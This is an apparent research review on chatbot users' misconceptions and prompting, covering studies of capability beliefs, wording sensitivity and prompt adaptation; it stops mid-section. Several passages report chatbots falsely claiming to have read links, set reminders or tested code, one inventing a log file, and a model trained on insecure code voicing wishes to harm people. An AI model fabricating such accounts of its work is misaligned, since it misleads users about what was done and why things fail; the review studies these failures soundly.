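An earlier attempt used a broader list, and the coders' agreement was only 0.52 on kappa, a statistic where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They couldn't agree, for example, whether a user who asks if a program "works" expects the chatbot to run it. The team then kept only misconceptions with clear examples, and kappa rose to 0.72 on a new set of conversations. The final list therefore leaves out beliefs that rarely show up in a transcript, such as the belief that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

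The four commonest misconceptions were these:

| What the prompt assumed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who did it in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

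In far fewer prompts, users assumed that the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation (8), could act on their computer (7), knew about the latest software versions (6) or would obey a typed command such as "clear" (5).

These counts don't show how common the beliefs are, because the screening probably missed some cases, and some users may have been testing what the chatbot could do. The same prompt can also be a mistake in one product and sensible in another. OpenAI began offering paying ChatGPT users a tool that runs Python in 2023, but WildChat's users had no such tool, even though they were using OpenAI's models. A user today may know that some chatbots can read links and still be wrong about whether the one they are using can.

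### How a wrong belief survives

When a prompt assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, the most informative reply was a refusal, such as "I cannot run the code myself". Sometimes the chatbot qualified its answer instead, for example by writing a program to collect data from a web page and adding that the details would depend on how the page was built. At other times it did a different task, such as writing a Python script when the user wanted a number, or attempted a sum without mentioning that it had no calculator.

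In the most misleading replies, the chatbot answered as if it had done what the user asked when it hadn't. One user gave it a link to documentation and got "key points from the linked website" that described a different method. Another asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one.

Only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access", and did not count the other kinds of reply. The remaining 69.3% includes qualified answers, substitute scripts and correct sums as well as fabrications, so it is not the fabrication rate.

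A chatbot's fabrication can mislead users about why something failed. In one conversation, a user asked for a program to analyse weather data and gave a link to the file. The chatbot couldn't open the file, so it guessed that the data had columns called Month, Day and Hour. When the program crashed, the chatbot told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that the columns existed. The user had good reason to suspect the data and no hint that the chatbot had never seen it.

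Even a careful user can be misled. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot can read links. They expect a chatbot that can read them to give a plausible summary 95% of the time and to refuse otherwise. They expect one that can't to refuse 25% of the time and invent a plausible summary 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one plausible summary should raise their belief from 50% to 56%:

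0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.56

After four such summaries in separate conversations, the belief reaches 72%. A single refusal at the start would have lowered it to 17%. These numbers are illustrative and assume a user who already knows that chatbots invent summaries. Someone who doesn't know that would be almost certain after the first one. The user could settle the question by opening the link and comparing the page with the summary, but someone who asked for a summary to avoid reading the page is unlikely to do so.

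The repeat rates in the table fit this account. Users who asked for an image usually learned at once that they would not get one, and none appeared again with the same request. Users who sent links often got a believable reply, and 18% sent links again in another conversation. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who saw an obvious failure may have left for another product, while those who got a fabricated answer had more reason to come back. The refusal rate for images is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers did not label conversations where the user seemed happy with Python code instead.

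Fabrication can also make honest refusals less believable. One user kept asking a chatbot to show the contents of a log file. At first it replied that it had no access, but it eventually made up a file and displayed it. Someone who has seen this could reasonably conclude that repeating a request will get past a refusal.

Experience also affects how users interpret failures. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on nonsensical answers. People with a computer science background or a lot of experience with language models treated such answers as errors and carried on, while novices thought the model had given them of its own accord.

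### The search-engine picture

Users write different prompts depending on whether they think of a language model as a search engine, a predictor of text or a character. Most of the example prompts below are illustrations that nobody has tested against each other.

A chatbot that can't search may give a wrong answer even when someone has recorded the right one, and a detailed citation from it is not a good sign that the source exists. A user who thinks of it as a search engine would expect otherwise. *PatchLens* (2026) includes a quiz question on why such a chatbot might cite a court case that does not exist. The correct answer is that it predicted likely text, just as it does when it produces true statements. One of the wrong options is that it retrieved the wrong entry from a stored database. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students mentioned invented or incorrect sources more often than any other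 problem, and these made up nearly a quarter of their comments about hallucination issues.

Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine works better when the chatbot does search the web. It would lead a user to write a better prompt by naming a source, as in "What does it cost to renew a passport, according to the government's own website? Include the link." But the same user might type "cover letter nurse", as if searching for an existing letter, and leave out the hospital, the job and their own experience.

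### The text-predictor picture

Viewing a model as a text predictor leads to less obvious predictions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

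Decoding a cipher is a good test, because each coded message has exactly one correct solution. McCoy and colleagues describe the model's problem with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a decoded sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how likely that sentence is in general. If the model decoded perfectly, only one sentence would fit and the second factor wouldn't matter, but with imperfect decoding, several sentences fit to some degree. Suppose the correct sentence fits twice as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is five times as likely in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then scores 2.5 times as high as the correct one. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model literally does this calculation.

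They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To get unlikely sentences, they took ordinary ones from news articles, replaced some words with improbable ones and then shuffled the order. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
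| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare rules) | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |

The mistakes could be fluent. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", but the correct answer was an ordinary remark about planning.

These percentages come from an older model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and found that it did substantially better in many of the tests but still showed the same patterns. Today's models are far more capable than either, and a chatbot that can run code can decode a simple cipher with a short program, so it isn't clear how much of the effect remains. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that it can't do them.

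A user with this picture would know to point out when a question differs from a famous one. A good prompt for a probability puzzle might be, "This is not the usual three-door problem. Here the host doesn't know where the prize is and opens a door at random." Without the warning, the model might answer the familiar version. The picture can lead to worse prompts if the user takes "predicts likely text" to mean "can only produce standard text". Three flatmates who split the rent in an unusual way might ask for "a standard flat-share agreement" and then rewrite it by hand, when they could have described their arrangement and got a suitable draft.

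### The character picture

The third picture starts from the same training and treats the chatbot as a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model which learns to predict text by many writers also learns to simulate many kinds of people. In their account, further training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier work, including a 2023 paper in which Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot conversations as role play.

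A user who thinks of the chatbot as a character can predict its reply by asking what that character would say next. The best evidence that this works comes from experiments on training. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if the model learned to play someone who would plant security flaws than if it learned only a coding habit. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also do as asked. These experiments did not test whether thinking of the chatbot as a character helps ordinary users, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this idea explains.

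One possible explanation for fabricated compliance is that the model is playing a helpful programmer. A human programmer who is asked to test code can run the test and report back, so a model playing that role may produce the report without running the test. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro.

Picturing the model as a character is much less useful for predicting accuracy. Some models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that a knowledgeable human character would be unlikely to make. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This defence is reasonable, but it means users can't tell from the character which questions the model will get wrong. The picture may even encourage the human projection that misled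 Dreyfuss and Raux's participants.

Picturing the chatbot as a character should help most with tone and point of view. Someone who wants criticism of a grant application could write, "You are a sceptical reviewer with forty more applications to read. Tell me where you would stop reading, and why." But this picture can spoil a prompt that relies on the character having actually done something. One WildChat user added "Test the code before submitting it if you can", as one might to a colleague. The chatbot could not run code, but it replied that it had tested the program on another website. It would have been safer to ask for tests that the user could run.

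No experiment seems to have given users these three pictures and compared the prompts they write. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes fairly close, because its materials include a video explaining next-word prediction, but the finding in its title is about the mental capacities people attribute to the models. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) found that students had fewer misconceptions, such as the belief that a model searches the web, after training a small model themselves, but it measured this through their explanations of strange output. A direct test would also have to vary the task, because the search-engine picture could easily lead users to write better prompts for finding passport fees but worse ones for drafting cover letters.

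## Turning an intention into a prompt

A user can know what they want, have a fair idea of what a chatbot can do, and still fail to get the result they want. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) saw this in ten people who were not AI experts and who tried to improve a chatbot that talked a cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Participants edited its instructions in plain English, then chatted with it to see the effect.

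Participants wrote much as they would have spoken to a person. They were polite, and they preferred to give the chatbot instructions rather than sample dialogue, although examples often worked well with GPT-3. They also drew conclusions from very little evidence. If an instruction worked in one conversation, they tended to consider the problem solved, and if it failed once, they tended to assume that the chatbot couldn't do what they wanted.

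A study of ten people using such an old model is limited evidence about prompting today. Developers have since trained chatbots to follow plain instructions, so avoiding examples probably hurts users' results less than it did. But larger studies from the following year also found that people struggled. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three academic institutions and found that they had trouble writing and editing prompts even for problems at their own level. Software automatically checked whether the generated code was correct, so failing to tell good code from bad can't fully explain their trouble.

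People who prompted at work made many small edits. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, analysed 57 sessions from a company's internal platform in 2023. The median session lasted 39 minutes, with 32 seconds between prompts. The most common edit reworded part of the prompt without changing its meaning (602 instances, compared with 306 for edits that changed the meaning). About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one, which suggests that users had forgotten what they had tried or weren't sure what would help.

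Users also edited their prompts in ways that made it hard to learn what worked. In 22% of cases they changed several parts of the prompt at once, and a fifth of edits came with a change of model or settings. Someone who rewords the instruction, swaps the document and switches models can't tell which change improved the answer. However, the researchers chose long sessions with many edits, so the sample leaves out people who got what they wanted on the second try.

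### Separating what a model can do from what users get

When a prompt fails, the model may be unable to produce what the user wants, or it may be able to produce it but not in response to that prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the total shortfall into two parts:

producibility gap = best possible output − best output the model can produce

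steerability gap = best output the model can produce − output the user gets

Suppose a user would give 95 points out of 100 to the best possible toast for Taylor, 90 to the best toast a chatbot could write, and 60 to the toast they actually get. The producibility gap is 5 points and the steerability gap is 30. Training the chatbot to write toasts better than its current best would recover at most 5 points, unless the training also made the chatbot easier to direct.

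A small steerability gap isn't always a good sign. A chatbot that gave everyone the same toast would be nearly useless, but it would have no steerability gap, because no prompt could get a better toast out of it.

The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know exactly what a user wants, or the best output the model could produce. Vafa's team solved both problems by having a model produce an output, showing it to a participant, and asking the participant to prompt the same model to reproduce it as closely as possible. The model had already produced the goal, so the producibility gap was zero, and any difference between the goal and the participant's result was the steerability gap. Other people judged the size of that difference.

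Participants in this task were given the goal, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. This removes much of the gulf of envisioning and leaves mostly the instruction gap, the problem of putting the goal into words.

### Five attempts at the same picture

The main study used ten image generators, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. The researchers produced 554 goal images from captions, and 277 people each had five attempts to reproduce one, seeing each result before revising their prompt. Raters then imagined that they had wanted the goal image and received the participant's image instead. They found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%.

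Revising the prompt helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

The participants were only partly at fault for this, since a participant could describe the goal image reasonably well and still get something else. Raters also compared each prompt with both the goal image and the image it produced, and in 54% of cases the participant's first prompt described the goal image better than the one the model generated.

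Chance also affected the results, because an image generator starts from a random number called a seed, and the same prompt gives different images with different seeds. Even someone who guessed the original caption word for word would probably have got a different image. When the researchers restricted one model to a single seed, participants came closer to their goals, but the model could produce fewer images. Letting participants choose the seed made no significant difference, presumably because they could not know which one to choose.

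The task is also stricter than most everyday uses. Someone who needs a drawing of a cat for a presentation would accept many different drawings, while these participants had to match one. So the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how often people are unhappy with the images they make for themselves. It is better evidence that users can't always get an image by describing it, even when the model can produce it. In a later experiment, people made more progress by choosing among suggested images than by rewriting prompts.

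### Improvement without learning

Participants' best image scored 23% higher on average than their first on a computer's measure of similarity. This increase could occur without any learning, because the best of five attempts tends to score higher than the first. If each attempt got a random score between 0 and 100, the first would average 50 and the best of five would average 83.

Vafa and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement could have happened this way. They took 100 participants' first prompts and asked GPT-4o to write variations of each. GPT-4o never received the goal image or the image produced by the first prompt, so it could not correct anything. The researchers generated an image from each variation, found the one closest to the goal, and compared the gain with the participant's own.

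Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when given as many rewrites as they had, and 87% when given 20. Much of their improvement could therefore have come from trying different prompts until one happened to work, rather than from learning to direct the model.

Luck may not explain the whole 52%, though. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and the goal images came from a collection of long, dense captions, so adding detail may have been good advice for this task even for a writer who couldn't see the picture. A person who learned to add detail would have learned something useful about prompting, but under this control, part of their gain would be counted as something a blind rewriter could do.

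### Rewriting headlines

The same study included a smaller test of language models with 62 people and 118 headlines. A model rewrote each news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the rewritten one. They could not use words that appeared only in the rewritten headline, because otherwise they could have told the model to copy it.

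The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. Raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time. The last headline was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of comparisons, so four rounds of revision had no detectable benefit. Claude was the only model whose last headline was closer more than half the time (59%), and that could easily be chance.

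The low satisfaction figure makes the results sound worse than they were. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, almost exactly in the middle. The ban on words also made the task harder than real use, where someone who wants the word "fiasco" in a headline can ask for it.

The lack of improvement is more worrying, because participants could compare each attempt with the goal and see what was wrong. Their corrections still didn't bring them closer to it on average. All five models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with human participants and newer models. These may follow instructions about style more closely, so the gap could be smaller today.

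### Why the effect of a wording is hard to foresee

A user correcting a prompt has to guess how new wording will change the answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested the effect of wording with 198 very difficult science questions. They put each question to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 100 times with several different prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

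Opening a prompt with "Please" rather than "I order you" greatly changed GPT-4o's success rate on some questions. On one question the rate was 61 percentage points higher with one opening, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. These are the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but each prompt was run 100 times, so the differences are much too large to be sampling noise.

Across all the questions, the differences mostly cancelled out. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right in most runs was 4.0 points higher with "I order you" than with "Please", but that difference could be chance. GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "Please". A user who tried both openings on a few questions could have concluded that politeness helps, or that it hurts, and either conclusion could have been wrong for the next question.

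Advice can also depend on how many mistakes a user will tolerate. Asking GPT-4o to answer in a set format raised the share of questions it got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, but raised the share it got right in most runs by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Statisticians call an effect that depends on the combination of two things an interaction. This invented example shows why interactions make prompting hard to learn:

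| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Wording B | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The right wording raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points on either question. But neither wording is better in general, so a user can't learn a rule such as "use A". They would have to know which wording suits each question, and they usually can't tell before trying.

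This pattern extends well beyond politeness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tested four models and found that the interaction between the wording and the example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. One wording was rarely the best for every example. The effect of wording also depends on the model. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changing the forms of words in prompts improved summarization by 23.6% for the larger Command R+ but worsened it by 16.4% for Llama 3 8B.

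Most of those models are old, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found similar effects in more than twenty models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They used a language model to reword benchmark questions and kept only the versions that other language models judged to have the same meaning. People who checked a sample agreed with those judgements about 97% of the time.

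They then counted the questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the typical model, these made up 55% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share was between 20% and 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a test of facts, because the models got most of the questions wrong in every wording.

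Random variation explains only part of why a model's answers differ when a question is reworded. When the small model Qwen-3 8B answered the same TruthfulQA question twice in the same wording, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, the figure was 17.2%. Rewording had a larger effect than repeating the question in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

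Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. If the accessibility is A and a user tries k wordings independently, then:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

chance that all of them work = Aᵏ

Suppose A is 0.7. With five wordings, the chance that at least one works is 99.8%, but the chance that all five work is only 17%. A user who keeps rewording the question until the answer is right will almost always succeed. They may then credit the final wording, when most other wordings would have worked too. This could be one way people pick up superstitions about prompting, like the calculator user who always pressed the enter key twice. Rewording until the answer is right also assumes that the user can recognise a right answer, and users often need help because they can't.

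A single attempt can also be misleading. For the typical model, the original wording of about 15% of TruthfulQA questions gave the opposite result from most other wordings. On MMLU, the figure was about 11%. The recipe chatbot's designers took this risk when they judged an instruction from one conversation, and so did the office workers in Desmond and Brachman's study each time they reworded a prompt and looked at one new answer.

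Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't always help. When Faghih's team switched on the reasoning mode of several Qwen3 models, 25% of MMLU questions became more accessible and 32% became less accessible. The share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 percentage points.

### When the wording matters less than what it leaves out

Some of the strongest models are far less sensitive to the prompt, at least on questions that are easy for them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school admission test with no special prompt, with a prompt that cast the model as an expert, and with a prompt that constrained the format. The leading models got 97% to 99% right in all three conditions.

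When accuracy is that high, wording can't make much difference. If two prompts each get 98% of the questions right, their results can differ on at most 4% of them. The result doesn't show that wording is unimportant for questions these models often get wrong.

An admission test is also unusual because each question contains all the information needed to answer it. The request "Write a toast for Taylor" leaves out that Taylor is retiring and likes golf, and a model that responded identically to every paraphrase of it would still lack those facts. Better models can let users worry less about phrasing, but without a clarifying question they can't recover a fact that only the user knows.

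*Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared raw prompts with prompts improved by a checklist and with prompts that used clarifying questions, on four types of task and three language model systems. The clarifying questions improved on the raw prompts, but their benefits were less consistent than the checklist's, and they usually required extra turns of conversation. With a checklist, the user can supply some of the missing details before sending the prompt, which is useful when they know those details but forgot to mention them.

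### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

Leaving something out of a prompt matters more when the AI works for hours before the user sees a result. The office workers in 2023 could send a new prompt every half minute, but someone who delegates a day of research has to foresee most of the problems.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The researchers compare the brief for the colleague to a compass, because it gave a direction and let the colleague decide how to proceed, and the brief for the AI to railway tracks, because it set out the route in detail.

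Participants' beliefs about the AI explain many of the differences:

| What participants believed about the AI | What they wrote for the AI | What they wrote for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the letter of an instruction and misses the intent | Step-by-step instructions and criteria for judging the work | Goals, with room to interpret them |
| It will carry on without stopping to question anything | Compulsory check-ins and rules for handling uncertainty | Open questions and reasons to care about the project |
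| It knows a great deal but not what matters here | Selected background material and approved sources | Enough orientation for an expert to get started |
| It can read almost unlimited text | Long documents with many linked resources | A short account that respects the reader's time |

One participant's project was to explore a new product opportunity. The brief for a colleague described the team, the reasons for the project, its goals and what would count as success. The brief for the AI contained all of this, plus a long note telling the AI to report every day on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. The note also told the AI to be creative, never to make assumptions and not to be too wordy. The participant worried that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead".

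The human briefs left out procedures, background and rules about when to ask for help, because participants trusted a colleague to "read between the lines" and find out what they needed. When briefing an AI, participants liked not having to motivate or persuade it, or maintain a working relationship with it.

Even a long prompt can't include decisions the user hasn't made. Participants wanted an AI that would examine the goal before starting, point out ambiguities and object to unclear requests, as a colleague might without being told to. Users who expect an AI to start work immediately have to find the ambiguities themselves, and a detailed list of steps may hide that the goal is still vague.

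These professionals expected a language model to need instructions that a person would not, whereas the recipe chatbot's designers expected it to take instructions as a person would. The professionals' approach also differs from the trend among ChatGPT users, whose prompts increasingly left things unstated between 2023 and 2025. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because long projects give people more reason to be explicit.

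Petridis and colleagues studied how people wrote the briefs but did not have an AI carry them out. Some of the professionals' long experience may have been with weaker models that needed more direction. Giving both versions to a current AI system would show whether the extra instructions prevented mistakes, made no difference, or stopped the AI from finding a better approach.

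## How users adapt their prompts with practice and with new models

Someone who learned to prompt on an older model may need different habits for a newer one. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a change helps. They ran a preregistered experiment in December 2023 with OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Both are now outdated, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but the method would work for any pair of models.

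### Ten attempts with an old or a new image generator

Each of the 1,893 participants in the final sample got one of 15 target pictures, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a basket of groceries. They had 25 minutes to reproduce it and had to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if they finished in the top fifth.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One used DALL-E 2. Another used DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's usual rewriting step, in which GPT-4 revises and expands the prompt before the image generator receives it. The third also used DALL-E 3, but with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone. GPT-4 still changed 59% of this group's prompts, but it changed them less. Participants didn't know which model they had, so its reputation could not influence them. They also didn't know that software might rewrite their prompts.

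The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, which removed much of the random variation between images. With the rewriting mostly suppressed, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users' prompts were also 24% longer but had about the same share of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the extra words described the picture.

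Participants seem to have learned from one failed attempt that the software would not remember earlier prompts. The instructions had explained this, but many participants still referred to their first prompt in their second one, and scores dipped. From the third attempt on, such references became rare and scores recovered.

### Running the old prompts on the new model

The 0.0164 gain combines a better model with different prompts. To separate them, Jahani's team "replayed" the prompts, running those from the DALL-E 2 group and the lightly rewritten DALL-E 3 group on both models. If Q is the average score, "old prompts" are those people wrote for DALL-E 2, and "new prompts" are those people wrote for DALL-E 3, then:

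model effect = Q(old prompts, new model) − Q(old prompts, old model)

prompting effect = Q(new prompts, new model) − Q(old prompts, new model)

The model effect accounted for 0.0084 of the total gain, or 51%, and the prompting effect accounted for 0.0079, or about 49%.

This even split is less reliable than it looks, partly because it depends on which change is counted first. Counting the change in prompts first would attribute 12% of the gain to prompting and 88% to the model, because on DALL-E 2 the new prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that could be chance. The longer descriptions were useful only with a model that could follow them. The 49% is best understood as the share of the gain that users would miss if they got the new model but kept writing the old prompts.

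The estimate of the prompting effect is also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, and the replay was an exploratory analysis that the researchers added months later. Some of the effect may not be adaptation. Participants wrote their first prompts before seeing any output, so those prompts should have been equally good on average in both groups, and the gap between the groups on the first attempt should have equalled the model effect of 0.0084. A line fitted to the gap starts higher, at about 0.012, so the DALL-E 3 group may have written slightly better prompts by chance. The line then rises by about 0.001 with each attempt, which is better evidence that people adapted.

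No participant switched models, so the experiment shows what people learn to write for each model when they start fresh, but not whether habits from an old model hold them back on a new one.

### Why hidden rewriting hurt

When GPT-4 could rewrite the prompts, the advantage over DALL-E 2 fell by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), from 0.0164 to 0.0069. Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. OpenAI intended the rewriting to improve image quality, but these participants wanted one particular picture. One asked for a mostly white painting with red and blue lines in the centre. Adding a gold frame and a gallery wall might make the image more attractive but further from the target.

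Participants whose DALL-E 3 prompts were secretly rewritten by GPT-4 wrote prompts about as long as those in the other DALL-E 3 group, so they probably put in similar effort and lost some of the benefit. Hidden rewriting could also make it harder to learn how to prompt, because a user who changes one word may get an image from a prompt that GPT-4 changed in ten places. The experiment didn't test this effect on learning separately. Someone with only a vague idea for a picture might welcome the added details.

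This result seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that blind rewriting matched about half of users' improvement, but the two teams scored rewrites differently. Jahani's team scored every prompt after a single rewrite. Vafa's team generated several rewrites and counted only the one that came closest to the target, so blind rewriting is useful if somebody can discard the bad versions.

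### What trial and error can achieve

The two studies also measured different kinds of improvement. Vafa's team compared each user's first and best attempts on one model, while Jahani's compared prompts that two groups wrote for two models. People could produce both results by trying variations and keeping whatever works. These scores are invented:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 50 |
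| New model | 60 | 70 |

Suppose everyone tries both lengths, keeps the better one, and picks at random if they tie. On the old model, half the users choose short prompts and half choose long ones, and the average score is 50. On the new model, everyone chooses long prompts and scores 70. The old prompts average 65 on the new model, so the formula attributes 15 points to the model and 5 to prompting, even though no user has formed a belief about what the new model can do. The new prompts score 50 on the old model, the same as the old prompts, which is similar to the experiment's result. A blind rewriter that happened to lengthen a short prompt would gain the same 10 points on the new model as a person would.

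Some evidence suggests that participants worked this way. When a prompt happened to produce an image closer to the target than it usually would, participants couldn't know that this was luck. They tended to make their next prompt longer and more similar to that one.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Promptile*, found similar habits when they analysed 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and interviewed them. One participant shortened a long request for a narrative presentation to "storytelling expression for academic settings" and kept reusing that phrase. Another would drop a wording that performed poorly "even if I believe the prompt bears what I want". Nine people are too few to show how common these habits are. The second participant's remark suggests they trust results over their own idea of what the words should do, which is sensible but gives them little idea of what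 will work on the next model.

### Carrying prompts over to a new language model

Nobody seems to have repeated the full replay experiment with people prompting language models. *Prompt Migration*'s example of OpenAI warning developers about GPT-4.1 suggests that old prompts can fail after an upgrade, but they don't always. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) took a prompt optimized for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and ran it on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly improved it. Some automatically adapted prompts reduced errors on the basic test because the model declined to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second set of questions. The study tested one developer's prompt on one pair of models, so it shows only that the benefit of adapting can be close to zero.

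Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of WildChat, the collection of chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues searched for misconceptions. They separated each request from the phrasing around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of tasks but settled on two to four kinds of phrasing within about five conversations. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Users settled on different styles, with no sign that practice led them all to the same good one.

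Users may loosen these habits when they move to a new model. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that their first GPT-4 prompts differed from their last GPT-3.5 prompts much more than those last prompts differed from each other. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration, but the result would look the same if users had switched once to a new fixed wording or had brought different tasks to GPT-4. The comparison also measured only changes in wording, so the new prompts may not have worked any better.

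### Why requests to ChatGPT became less explicit

Šekrst and Karlić compared 2,000 ChatGPT prompts from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. A user who would once have written "translate this to English" might now write "to English", or paste the text with no instruction. Sentence fragments and material pasted without instructions rose from 23.8% of indirect requests in 2023 to 40.0% in 2025.

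The share fell by 12.2 points even among opening prompts, so longer conversations don't explain the whole drop. They could explain some of it, since a prompt like "Do the same for the rest" makes sense only after an earlier request. But if the mix of opening and later prompts had stayed as it was in 2023, the overall drop would still have been about 14 points.

The measure records only whether a prompt names the action. Someone who pastes in a ten-page contract without an instruction has written an implicit prompt but has still supplied a lot of information. The trend is therefore compatible with the longer prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3.

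Šekrst and Karlić attribute the trend to users' changed expectations, but a system that handles imperfect prompts better could produce it even if those expectations stayed the same. People who type fragments because they are in a hurry have no reason to stop if fragments work as well as full sentences.

A simple mathematical model that Jahani and colleagues use shows why better systems could lead people to write either more or less:

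output quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into the prompt. If each unit of effort takes k off the user's payoff, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k) / (θs). Jahani and colleagues state that this amount rises with capacity, but under their formula it rises only while θs is below about 2.7 times k, and then falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, raising the capacity from 0.15 to 0.3 raises the best effort from 2.7 to 3.7, but raising it again to 0.9 lowers the best effort to 2.4. A better model at first makes extra effort more worthwhile, but eventually a little effort is enough. Users can follow this pattern just by noticing when extra typing is no longer worthwhile.

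New users may also account for some of the trend, since ChatGPT gained many between 2023 and 2025. The trends were reversed in Šekrst and Karlić's preliminary sample from a Reddit forum where ChatGPT users discuss prompting. Running both years' prompts on both years' models would show how much the newer models make up for weaker prompts. To find out what users believed, researchers would have to ask them which short prompts they expected to fail.

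### Whether experienced users succeed more often

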